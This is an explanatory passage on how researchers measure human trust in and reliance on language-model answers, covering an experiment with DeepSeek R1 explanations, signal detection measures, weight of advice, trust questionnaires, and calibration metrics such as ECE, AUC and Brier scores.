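In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether explanations help people judge answers they can't check. They took mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants were high-school graduates, who had studied these subjects but were unlikely to be able to solve such hard problems. Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning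 before it answers. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Participants said whether they thought each answer was correct, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgement on top of a $3 fee.

Palod and colleagues randomly assigned participants to five groups of 25:

- The first group saw only the problem and the answer.
- The second also saw the reasoning trace, which is everything DeepSeek R1 had written before answering.
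- The third saw a summary of the trace by another model, similar to what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users.
- The fourth saw a one-sided explanation. A model received the problem and the answer and had to explain why the answer was correct, even if it wasn't.
- The fifth saw a two-sided explanation, with reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong.

The paper includes a two-sided explanation for one right answer, to a problem about an integral. The reasons against the answer are all mistakes that someone could make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 at one step, with no claim that DeepSeek R1 made any of them.

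| Participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False-trust share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

### Precision, recall and the false-trust share

The first two columns give the right-acceptance and wrong-acceptance rates. Computer scientists call the right-acceptance rate *recall*. They also use *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are right. The false-trust share is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so it equals 1 minus precision.

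The people who read traces judged 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. They accepted 75 of the right answers and 54 of the wrong ones, or 129 in all. Their recall was 75%, their precision was 75 ÷ 129 = 58.1%, and their false-trust share was 54 ÷ 129 = 41.9%.

Palod and colleagues call this share "false trust", but it counts only outcomes, so it includes wrong answers that people had good reason to accept.

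A single score can combine precision and recall. The paper uses

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall),

where β sets how much recall counts. With β = 1 the two count equally, and reasoning traces come first with 0.658. With β = 0.5 precision counts for more, which suits situations where accepting a wrong answer is the costlier mistake. The paper puts two-sided explanations first on this version, with 0.606 against 0.589 for traces. However, the precision and recall that it reports for traces, 57.9% and 76.0%, give 0.608. Traces are therefore level with two-sided explanations or very slightly ahead.

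### Whether explanations raised false trust

The paper concludes that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with seeing the answer alone. But by the paper's own formula, the group that saw only the answer had the highest false-trust share.

Palod and colleagues mention this high figure in a footnote. They believe that people who saw only the answer knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones. This is plausible, because people who can't tell them apart accept both kinds equally often. If half of all the answers are wrong, half of the answers they accept will be wrong too, and 47.3% is close to half. But if Palod and colleagues are right, the explanations must have helped people tell the answers apart, at least a little. This conflicts with the paper's claim that traces and one-sided explanations are persuasive without being informative.

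The claim seems to rest on the overall acceptance rate. People who read traces accepted 64.5% of all answers, compared with 57.3% in the answer-only group, and the paper presents this increase as a sign of indiscriminate trust. But the whole increase came from right answers. Both groups accepted 54% of wrong answers. Only the one-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about four percentage points, and they raised acceptance of right answers by almost 14.

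The evidence for two-sided explanations is easier to interpret because the people who saw them accepted the same share of all answers as the answer-only group, 57.3%, but more of the right ones. Judging by the percentages, each group had 24 people rather than 25, so the two-sided group accepted 65 of 96 right answers and 45 of 96 wrong ones, while the answer-only group accepted 58 and 52. The paper describes two-sided explanations as the only kind with which people both accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones, but summaries also had both effects, to a smaller degree.

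### Discrimination and readiness to accept

People may accept more right answers because they have become better at recognising them or more willing to accept any answer. Signal detection theory separates these two causes.

The theory assumes that each answer gives the participant an impression of how right it seems. Right answers make a stronger impression on average, but some wrong answers seem more convincing than some right ones. The participant accepts every answer whose impression is above a certain threshold, the *criterion*. If the impressions from right and wrong answers follow two normal curves with the same spread, the researcher can calculate two numbers from the acceptance rates. In the form given in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), they are

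d′ = z(right-acceptance rate) − z(wrong-acceptance rate)

c = −½ × [z(right-acceptance rate) + z(wrong-acceptance rate)].

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes 0.67 and 84% becomes about 1. The first number, d′ ("d prime"), measures discrimination. It is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in units of their spread, and is 0 for someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The second, c, is the criterion's position relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is positive for people reluctant to accept answers and negative for people who accept them readily.

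*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same model in reverse, with the acceptance rates calculated from d′ and c:

right-acceptance rate = Φ(d′ ÷ 2 − c)

wrong-acceptance rate = Φ(−d′ ÷ 2 − c),

where Φ converts a position on the normal curve back into a percentage. Lowering the criterion raises both rates at once.

For reasoning traces, z(0.750) is 0.674 and z(0.540) is 0.100, so d′ is 0.57 and c is −0.39. The table applies the formulas to the acceptance rates from Palod and colleagues, who did not calculate d′ or c themselves. It also gives a 95% range for d′ that treats every judgement as independent.

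| Participants saw | d′ | 95% range for d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.16 | −0.20 to 0.52 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 0.44 | 0.08 to 0.80 | −0.42 |
| Summary of the trace | 0.39 | 0.03 to 0.74 | −0.22 |
| Reasoning trace | 0.57 | 0.21 to 0.94 | −0.39 |
| Two-sided explanation | 0.54 | 0.18 to 0.90 | −0.19 |

People who read traces told right answers from wrong ones about as well as those who read two-sided explanations, but were more willing to accept answers. If they had kept their d′ of 0.57 and used the other group's criterion, they would have accepted 68% of right answers and 46% of wrong ones, almost exactly as the two-sided group did. Which group did better depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one, and measures based on payoffs include this difference explicitly.

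No group was good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Under the model's assumptions, a d′ of 0.57 means that a randomly chosen right answer would seem more convincing than a randomly chosen wrong one about 66% of the time. In the answer-only group, the figure would be 54%. Both figures are AUROCs and are lower than the typical values that Yona and colleagues report for language models' own confidence, though on different questions.

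The calculation pools everyone in a group, which can make people look worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than they are. Suppose two people each have a d′ of 1, but one accepts answers readily (c = −1) and the other reluctantly (c = 1). The first accepts 93% of right answers and 69% of wrong ones, and the second accepts 31% of right answers and 7% of wrong ones. On average, they accept 62% of right answers and 38% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 0.62.

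Calculating d′ for each person avoids this but needs more than four wrong answers per person. Anyone who rejects all four has a wrong-acceptance rate of 0, and z(0) is minus infinity. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. Rejecting all four wrong answers then counts as a rate of 0.5 ÷ 5 = 10%, and accepting all four right answers as 90%. A participant with a perfect record would get a d′ of 2.56, a value that depends heavily on the correction.

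### What 25 people per group can show

Each acceptance rate in the experiment comes from about 100 judgements, so a measured wrong-acceptance rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 64%. The paper describes the increase in false trust as significant but gives no confidence intervals or significance tests for these comparisons.

The difference in d′ between the trace group and the answer-only group is 0.41 (95% range −0.09 to 0.92). Between the two-sided group and the answer-only group, it is 0.38 (95% range −0.13 to 0.89). Both ranges include zero, so either kind of explanation may have made no difference to how well people told right answers from wrong ones. The two-sided group's wrong-acceptance rate was seven points lower than the answer-only group's, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

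People who read traces accepted 14.6 percentage points more of the right answers than the answer-only group, with a range of about 2 to 28. This is the firmest result, but the range is too narrow because it treats each person's four judgements of right answers as independent. If two judgements by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, then by the formula in the previous section 100 judgements count as about 77 independent ones, and the corrected range just includes zero.

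The choice of problems adds further uncertainty. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, and two of these had wrong answers, so half of the judgements about wrong answers concerned the same two problems.

### Participants who could not solve the problem

Before seeing the model's answer, participants said whether they knew the answer to the problem, might be able to solve it with more time, or couldn't solve it. Those who couldn't solve it are most like the patient with the painkiller question. When they saw only the model's answer, 46.7% of their judgements were correct, slightly worse than a coin toss. This rose to 51.2% with one-sided explanations, 56.7% with two-sided explanations, 57.0% with summaries and 58.9% with traces. Their false-trust share was also lowest with traces, at 43.9%, compared with 45.9% with two-sided explanations.

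Two-sided explanations did best among people who thought they might solve the problem with more time. In that group, 64.0% of judgements were correct and the false-trust share was 35.7%. Arguments against an answer may be more useful to people who know enough to weigh them.

People who said they knew the answer did best with no explanation (80.0% correct) and worst with a two-sided one (61.5%). Perhaps the arguments made some of them doubt what they knew. But these percentages probably come from very few judgements. The 61.5% would fit eight correct judgements out of 13, and the same group's false-trust share of 28.6% would fit two wrong answers among seven accepted.

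After each judgement, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They found one-sided explanations helpful most often, in 83% of cases, even though another model had written them without seeing any of DeepSeek R1's reasoning. They found the actual traces helpful in only 56.5% of cases.

The paper's percentages make it possible to work out how many answers people accepted in each case.

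| Trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Not helpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |

When participants felt that they had followed the reasoning, they accepted almost every answer. That feeling was a weak guide to whether the answer was right, since 55% of the answers with traces they rated helpful were correct, compared with 44% of the others. But participants rated the traces after judging the answers. Some may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided to believe the answer, so we can't tell from the ratings whether feeling helped made people accept more answers.

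### When the model is right more often

Palod and colleagues made half of the answers wrong on purpose. They point out that if a model is nearly always right, people who trust every answer will rarely be mistaken, and all kinds of explanation will appear to work well. But a false-trust share measured at 50% accuracy can't be carried over to a more accurate model. If *p* is the base rate (the share of the model's answers that are right), *h* the right-acceptance rate and *f* the wrong-acceptance rate, then

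false-trust share = (1 − *p*) × *f* ÷ [*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*].

The numerator is the share of all answers that are wrong and accepted, and the denominator is the share of all answers that are accepted. For traces and a model that is right 95% of the time, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is 0.05 × 0.54 ÷ (0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.54) = 3.7%. The table shows how this share changes with the base rate if people's acceptance rates stay the same.

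| Share of the model's answers that are right | Answer only | Reasoning trace | Two-sided explanation | Accepting every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.3% | 41.9% | 40.9% | 50% |
| 80% | 18.3% | 15.3% | 14.8% | 20% |
| 95% | 4.5% | 3.7% | 3.5% | 5% |

When 95% of answers are right, the differences between the groups nearly disappear, and judging each answer is hardly better than accepting them all. Of 1,000 answers, 950 would be right and 50 wrong. People who judged as the trace group did would accept about 712 right answers and 27 wrong ones, so they would catch 23 errors but reject 238 right answers. Rejecting that many right answers might be sensible for questions about blood thinners, if a pharmacist could settle the rejected ones, and foolish for pub-quiz questions.

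Acceptance rates would probably rise, because people who learn that a model is usually right have good reason to accept more of its answers. If the trace readers became less strict and accepted 95% of right answers, with no change in their d′, they would accept 86% of wrong ones. Their false-trust share would then be 4.5% instead of 3.7%. A better model's remaining errors may also be harder to spot, which would lower d′.

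*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same arithmetic with breast-cancer screening. In the example, 1% of women have cancer, and a mammogram detects 80% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy women. Only about 7% of the women with a positive result have cancer, but physicians often put the figure at 80%. A reader makes the same mistake if she learns that users accept 75% of right answers and concludes that 75% of the answers they accept are right.

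When most advice is right, readiness to accept it can also look like good judgement. In the car-price experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the advice was right 75% of the time. Adding explanations raised what the researchers call appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how they presented the advice. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Suppose an explanation makes people follow four more in every 100 pieces of advice, regardless of whether the advice is right. They gain 0.75 × 4 = 3 correct decisions and lose 0.25 × 4 = 1, so their score rises by two percentage points, although they may be no better at telling right advice from wrong.

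### How far people move towards advice

When the answer is a number, people can do more than accept or reject it, because they can also settle on a figure in between. Experiments that use the judge-advisor procedure, in which participants answer before and after the advice, often measure this with the *weight of advice*. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, define it as

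(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

If a man expects a car repair to cost €400, a chatbot estimates €500, and he revises his estimate to €430, the weight of advice is 30 ÷ 100 = 0.3. It would be 0 if he had kept to €400 and 1 if he had adopted the chatbot's figure.

According to Love and colleagues, studies typically report an average weight of about 0.3, so people tend to favour their own estimates. But an average of 0.3 can mean that everybody moves 30% of the way towards the advice, or that people ignore it 70% of the time and adopt it in full the rest of the time. Love and colleagues describe earlier research in which the weights clustered around 0, 0.5 and 1, which suggests a mixture of strategies.

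In their own experiment, 89 people estimated the proportions of blue and orange in a display and then saw a machine's recommendation. Some gave more weight to recommendations far from their own estimate, and others gave them less. The most common pattern was to average the two, whatever the distance. Participants saw the true proportions after every trial, so, unlike the patient, they could learn how good the machine was.

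The weight of advice doesn't show whether the man was right to move toward the chatbot's figure. If the repair really costs €420, he has cut his error from €20 to €10, and adopting the chatbot's figure would have raised it to €80. If it costs €500, he should have adopted that figure. A researcher who has the correct answer can compare his errors before and after the advice to judge whether the move helped.

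The formula can't be used when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of patients with schizophrenia, excluded 2.33% of answers for this reason. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* used the correct answers as advice, so the cases it excluded for this reason were exactly those in which the participant's first estimate was correct.

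People also sometimes move beyond the advice or away from it. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* counts every weight above 1 as 1, and reports that such overshooting occurs in about 6% of cases in the literature. Like many versions of the formula, the one it uses ignores plus and minus signs. If the man had gone down to €370 after hearing €500, he would get the same weight of 0.3 as when he went up to €430. Researchers who use that version have to check separately for moves away from the advice.

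### Counting only the disagreements

For answers that are simply right or wrong, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that also compare people's answers before and after advice. von Felten and colleagues explain that both measures use only cases in which either the first answer or the advice was right, but not both:

- *Relative AI reliance* covers cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right. It is the share of them in which the person switched to the right answer.
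- *Relative self-reliance* covers cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong. It is the share of them in which the person kept the right answer.

Suppose a group of people answer 200 questions, with these invented results.

| First answer | Advice | Questions | Final answer right | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 60 | 45 | Relative AI reliance = 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75 |
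| Right | Wrong | 20 | 8 | Relative self-reliance = 8 ÷ 20 = 0.40 |
| Right | Right | 100 | 100 | None |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 | None |

The ideal score is 1 on both measures. People who always follow advice score 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and people who never follow it score 0 and 1, so neither measure means much without the other. Among these disagreements, relative AI reliance is the right-acceptance rate, and 1 minus relative self-reliance is the wrong-acceptance rate. The two measures therefore add up to more than 1 only when people accept right advice more often than wrong advice. Here people followed 75% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice, so the sum is 0.75 + 0.40 = 1.15.

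A gain on one measure and a loss on the other may have the same cause. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on features of the case, and lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The baselines differ, so the two results can't simply be added, but they suggest that examples mainly made people more willing to follow the advice.

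In the table of invented results, the measures leave out 120 of the 200 questions, and relative self-reliance depends on only 20. As the model improves, there are fewer cases in which it is wrong and the user is right. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases of initial agreement because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or on her own judgement. The traditional view described by Raees and Papangelis includes these cases. Under that view, someone who starts with a wrong answer, receives wrong advice and stays wrong has over-relied on the AI, whereas Schemmer and colleagues' measures don't count her.

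The excluded cases may still matter for trust. Someone who guesses wrongly and then sees a chatbot give the same wrong answer may go from 55% sure to 90% sure without changing her answer. If a question has three or more options, she might also switch from one wrong answer to another because the chatbot suggested it. Switching this way is reliance on wrong advice, but the four outcomes used in the measures don't include it.

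These measures also require users to give a meaningful answer of their own before seeing the model's. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, only people who said they knew the answer did this. Everyone else went straight to the model's answer, as the patient did, so the researchers could record only which of the model's answers those people accepted.

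## Questionnaires and confidence ratings

Counts of accepted answers do not measure how strongly people believed them. Researchers measure belief by asking people about either the system as a whole or one answer at a time.

### Trust questionnaires

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, proposed a questionnaire with 12 statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven include "The system is reliable", "The system has integrity" and "I am familiar with the system". Researchers can calculate a single trust score by reversing the scores for the five distrust statements and averaging all 12.

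A journal version of the Trust in Automated Systems Survey appeared in 2000. In *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues single it out for its popularity. Researchers now use its statements for language models too. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), people rated the statements after using a language model to help them plan a trip, solve a quiz or summarise an article.

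Jian and colleagues based the statements on how people understand words, because earlier questionnaires had relied on competing theories of trust. They assembled 96 words related to trust or distrust with help from seven students of linguistics or English. Another 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust. Other participants compared 30 of the words in pairs, and the researchers wrote one statement for each group of similar words. They put trust and distrust on one scale because the words' ratings for the two were strongly negatively correlated (about −0.95).

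People in these studies judged words rather than the finished statements, and no one used an actual machine. Jian and colleagues recommended testing the questionnaire by making a system gradually worse and checking whether people both relied on it less and scored it lower.

Even a questionnaire that passed this test could not show whether people trust the right answers. Suppose two users each read ten right and ten wrong answers from a chatbot. The first accepts nine of the right answers and one of the wrong ones, and the second accepts five of each. Because both accepted half of what they read, they could both give the chatbot a trust score of 5, even though the first user was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Some of the statements also have little to do with accuracy. Someone who knows from long experience that a chatbot is often wrong would still raise its trust score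 by saying that they are familiar with it.

### When scores and behaviour diverge

Martin-Boyle and colleagues had 26 people answer questions about research papers with two programs. One of them, PaperTrail, showed which evidence supported each claim in the model's answer. People reported less trust in the language model when they used PaperTrail, but the researchers found no significant change in how much they relied on its answers. With so few participants, the study could have missed a small change. The researchers suggest that people may have trusted the model less but PaperTrail's display more, in which case it was reasonable to rely on the answers as much as before.

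*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) used interviews and think-aloud sessions and found that students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more. The students rated the experts' knowledge more highly but faced social barriers to asking them. Someone predicting the students' behaviour from a questionnaire about trust would have expected them to rely more on the experts.

Trust scores and behaviour can also agree with each other without reflecting accuracy alone. In the last of four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with either a language model or another person, and saw the right answer after each conversation. They estimated that helpful models and helpful human advisers had said incorrect things about equally often. But a helpful record improved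 reliability ratings only for the model, and it increased people's use of advice more when the adviser was a model than when it was a person. One explanation Jones and colleagues suggest is that the human advisers often explained right answers badly.

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of reliance and found that 20 included some subjective measure, most often a confidence rating. They conclude that these measures record impressions of a system and do not necessarily show whether people rely on it appropriately.

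### Rating one answer at a time

A rating of each answer can show whether trust rises and falls with accuracy, if the researcher asks the right question. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their own decisions from 1 to 7. Average confidence was 5.80 to 5.86 when the AI's advice was correct and 5.59 to 5.76 when it was incorrect, depending on the kind of explanation they saw. Someone who rejects wrong advice should be confident in that decision, so the small difference does not necessarily mean that participants could not tell correct advice from incorrect advice. It is also impossible to say whether 5.8 out of 7 is too high.

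Both problems disappear if people state the probability, from 0 to 100%, that the model's answer is right. The researcher can then compare these ratings with the answer key. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far the ratings are from the actual frequency of right answers. The researcher sorts the answers into groups with similar ratings, often called bins, and calculates

ECE = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group) × |average rating − share right|.

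The vertical bars give the size of the difference without its sign. An ECE of 0 is perfect, and 0.2 means that confidence ratings differ from accuracy by 20 percentage points on average.

Discrimination must be measured separately, using the AUROC (AUC for short) described earlier for models' confidence. For people's ratings, the AUC is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher rating, with ties counting as half. Unlike d′, it does not assume that people's impressions are normally distributed.

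Unlike d′, it does not assume that people's impressions follow normal curves.

Suppose three users rate the same ten answers, six of which are right.

| | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating for answers 1–5 (four right, one wrong) | 60% | 95% | 80% |
| Rating for answers 6–10 (two right, three wrong) | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.275 | 0 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.240 | 0.291 | 0.200 |

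Anna is perfectly calibrated, because 60% of the answers are right, but she can't tell the right ones from the wrong ones. Ben can partly tell them apart, but he is overconfident. His ratings are 15 points too high for the first five answers and 40 points too high for the others, so his ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.275. There are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Ben rated the right answer higher in 12 pairs and rated both the same in 10. Counting each tie as half, his AUC is (12 + 5) ÷ 24 = 0.71.

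Carla ranks the answers exactly as Ben does, but her ratings match how often the answers are correct. Ben could make his ratings as accurate as hers by learning that the answers he rates 95% are correct 80% of the time, and those he rates 80% are correct 40% of the time. Anna can't do this because she gives every answer the same rating.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a similar correction for a language model. GPT-4.1 was right in 296 of 554 decisions (53%), but its average confidence was 97%. Rescaling its confidence brought the average down to 53% and cut the ECE from 0.442 to 0.157. The AUC hardly changed, falling from 0.64 to 0.62.

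ECE does not show whether people are too confident or too cautious, and errors in opposite directions cancel out within a group. If two people both report 70% confidence, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 50%, the group looks perfectly calibrated.

### Paying for truthful ratings

People may not bother to report what they really think, or may say 100% because it sounds decisive. A researcher can make honesty pay with the reward described earlier, 1 − (*q* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The amount that it subtracts, averaged over all the answers, is the *Brier score*. If someone believes that an answer has probability *p* of being right but states *q*, her expected score is

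*p* × (1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*) × *q*² = *p* × (1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

What she says doesn't affect the first part, and the second part is zero only if she states exactly what she believes. If she receives $1 minus the score for each answer and is 70% sure, she earns an average of 79 cents by saying 70% and 70 cents by saying 100%, as in the earlier forecasting example. If the researcher subtracted the plain distance between *q* and *y* instead of its square, she would average 58 cents by saying 70% and 70 cents by saying 100%, so she would earn more by exaggerating.

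The incentive is weak near her true confidence, since saying 80% when she believes 70% costs her only one cent on average. It also works only if she tries to maximize her average earnings. Someone who dislikes risk may say 50%, which earns 75 cents whether the answer is right or wrong. The researcher can reduce this problem by paying in chances to win a fixed prize.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. In the example, Anna scores 0.04 worse than Carla because she can't tell right answers from wrong ones, and Ben scores 0.09 worse than Carla because he is overconfident. Ben therefore scores worse than Anna, although he knows more about which answers are right. Scores can be compared only between users who rated the same set of answers. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, a user who gives every answer 95% confidence scores about 0.05, far better than Carla, without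 distinguishing between any of the answers.

### Model confidence and human confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used ECE and AUC to compare people's ratings with the model's own confidence in the same answers. They recruited 301 people in the United States, who each read a model's answers and explanations for 40 questions and stated the probability that each answer was right. Some people saw multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of school and professional exams, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini. Most participants lacked the knowledge to answer the exam questions themselves.

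Participants never saw the model's confidence. For the exam questions, Steyvers and colleagues took it from the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A to D. For the trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "true".

In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' usual explanations. The table also includes results from a second experiment, in which the wording matched the model's confidence.

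| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ECE (lower is better)** | | | |
| Model's confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| People, normal explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| People, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **AUC (higher is better)** | | | |
| Model's confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| People, normal explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| People, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

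With normal explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the exam questions, they were also clearly overconfident. There was no evidence that people who thought they knew a topic well did better. For GPT-3.5, their AUC was 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the others.

The choice of questions may have made people look more overconfident than they would be in ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover all levels of model confidence about evenly, which meant including many hard ones. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a large sample of trivia questions but on only 63% of those in the experiment. A participant who expected the accuracy measured in the large sample would have been 22 points too confident. The difference was smaller for GPT-3.5 (63% and 55%) and negligible for PaLM 2 (51% and 50%), so the choice of questions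 can't explain all of the overconfidence.

### Longer explanations

In the second experiment, 179 other people read responses in which the model wrote that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, a long explanation had about 115 words and a short one 34.

People rated answers with long explanations higher than those with short ones, and rated answers with no explanation lowest. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference.

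Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people read the explanations superficially and used their length to judge whether the answers were right. Length could not help in this study because the researchers had set it by instruction, regardless of accuracy.

More recent experiments also find that explanations raise confidence more than accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 37.0% of the time on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. Adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. When they could read its explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale and their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%.

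### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

People responded strongly to the model's claims about how sure it was. Steyvers and colleagues therefore asked what would happen if a model said "not sure" only when its confidence was low and "sure" only when it was high. They used the ratings they had already collected instead of building such a chatbot. Participants had seen "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" wordings in random order, and the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" for confidence up to 65%, "somewhat sure" up to 75% and "sure" above that.

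Both gaps between people and models were smaller among these ratings. Matched wording closed about a third to two thirds of the AUC gap, depending on the model. For GPT-4o mini, people became better calibrated than the model.

These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the AUC averaged 0.649 and the ECE averaged 0.203 over all the thresholds they tried, still better than with normal explanations. On the other hand, each participant saw many hedges that were unrelated to accuracy. People who used a chatbot that always hedged at the right times might learn to take its hedges more seriously.

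The instruction to sound unsure could also change the content of the model's explanation. In one example, the model correctly chose option A in a question about colliding carts, but its short "not sure" explanation ended by stating that the correct answer was D. In another experiment, with 81 people, the models instead rewrote their normal explanations to sound more or less sure, and the results were similar.

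After rating each exam answer, participants chose an answer of their own. They agreed with the model 82% of the time and were about as accurate as it was (51% and 52% for GPT-3.5, 45% and 47% for PaLM 2). When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Matched wording helped them recognise which of the model's answers were doubtful, but it did not make their own answers more accurate.

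This is less disappointing than it sounds, because participants had to choose one of four options and could not ask anyone else. If a user correctly judges that the model's answer has a 40% chance of being right and knows nothing about the other three options, each of those has a 20% chance, so she should keep the model's answer. A patient who learns that a reply about her painkiller has a 40% chance of being right can instead wait and ask a pharmacist before taking it.

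### Whether model confidence is a fair standard

The three models date from 2022 to 2024, and no one appears to have directly repeated the experiment with current ones. A suitable standard might also be harder to find for newer models. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested four models that reason before they answer. In models without such reasoning, the probabilities they assigned to their words were consistently better than their stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, but this was not consistently true of the four reasoning models.

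Models' stated confidence can also be unreliable. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared the Brier scores of 15 models on 200 questions, and several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states its confidence accordingly. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on one narrow task, picking out the answer that a seventeen-year-old had written, and found that the stated confidence of five was no useful guide to whether they were right. A user could therefore judge a model's answers as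 well as the model does and still judge them badly.

Even when a model's confidence is informative, it may be unfair to expect users to match it. Steyvers and colleagues' participants saw only the question and the model's text, so the gap in calibration partly reflects information they lacked. Someone who knew that GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of the exam questions could have said 55% every time and had an ECE of 0, better than the model's own 0.104, but an AUC of 0.50, which is chance level. Telling people how often a model is right could therefore remove much of their overconfidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

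The gap in discrimination may have arisen because people missed clues in the normal explanations, or because the model wrote about its good and bad answers in the same way. In the second case, even a perfect reader without knowledge of the subject would have had to guess. The improvement with matched wording fits this second possibility, because people used the model's confidence once the text expressed it. To measure how much people missed in the normal explanations, a researcher would need to know how well anyone could have judged the answers from that text alone.

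## Comparing users with an ideal decision-maker

A fair standard for a user is the best that anyone could do with the same information. Many studies of reliance use a stricter standard, the traditional view that Raees and Papangelis describe, in which people should accept every right answer and reject every wrong one. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with AI help, gives 0% as the ideal rate for both kinds of error, but adds that reaching it would require well-calibrated systems as well as discerning users. Even good calibration would not get users to zero. If 100 answers look alike and each has a 90% chance of being right, nobody without the answer key can tell which 10 or so are wrong.

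*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this standard outcome-graded reliance and raises two objections. The standard depends on a result that people don't know when they decide, so a patient who saw the best doctor in the world but was unlucky would count as having chosen wrongly. It can also rate one decision right and an identical one wrong. For example, two loan applications may have the same details and receive the same AI recommendation, yet one borrower repays and the other defaults.

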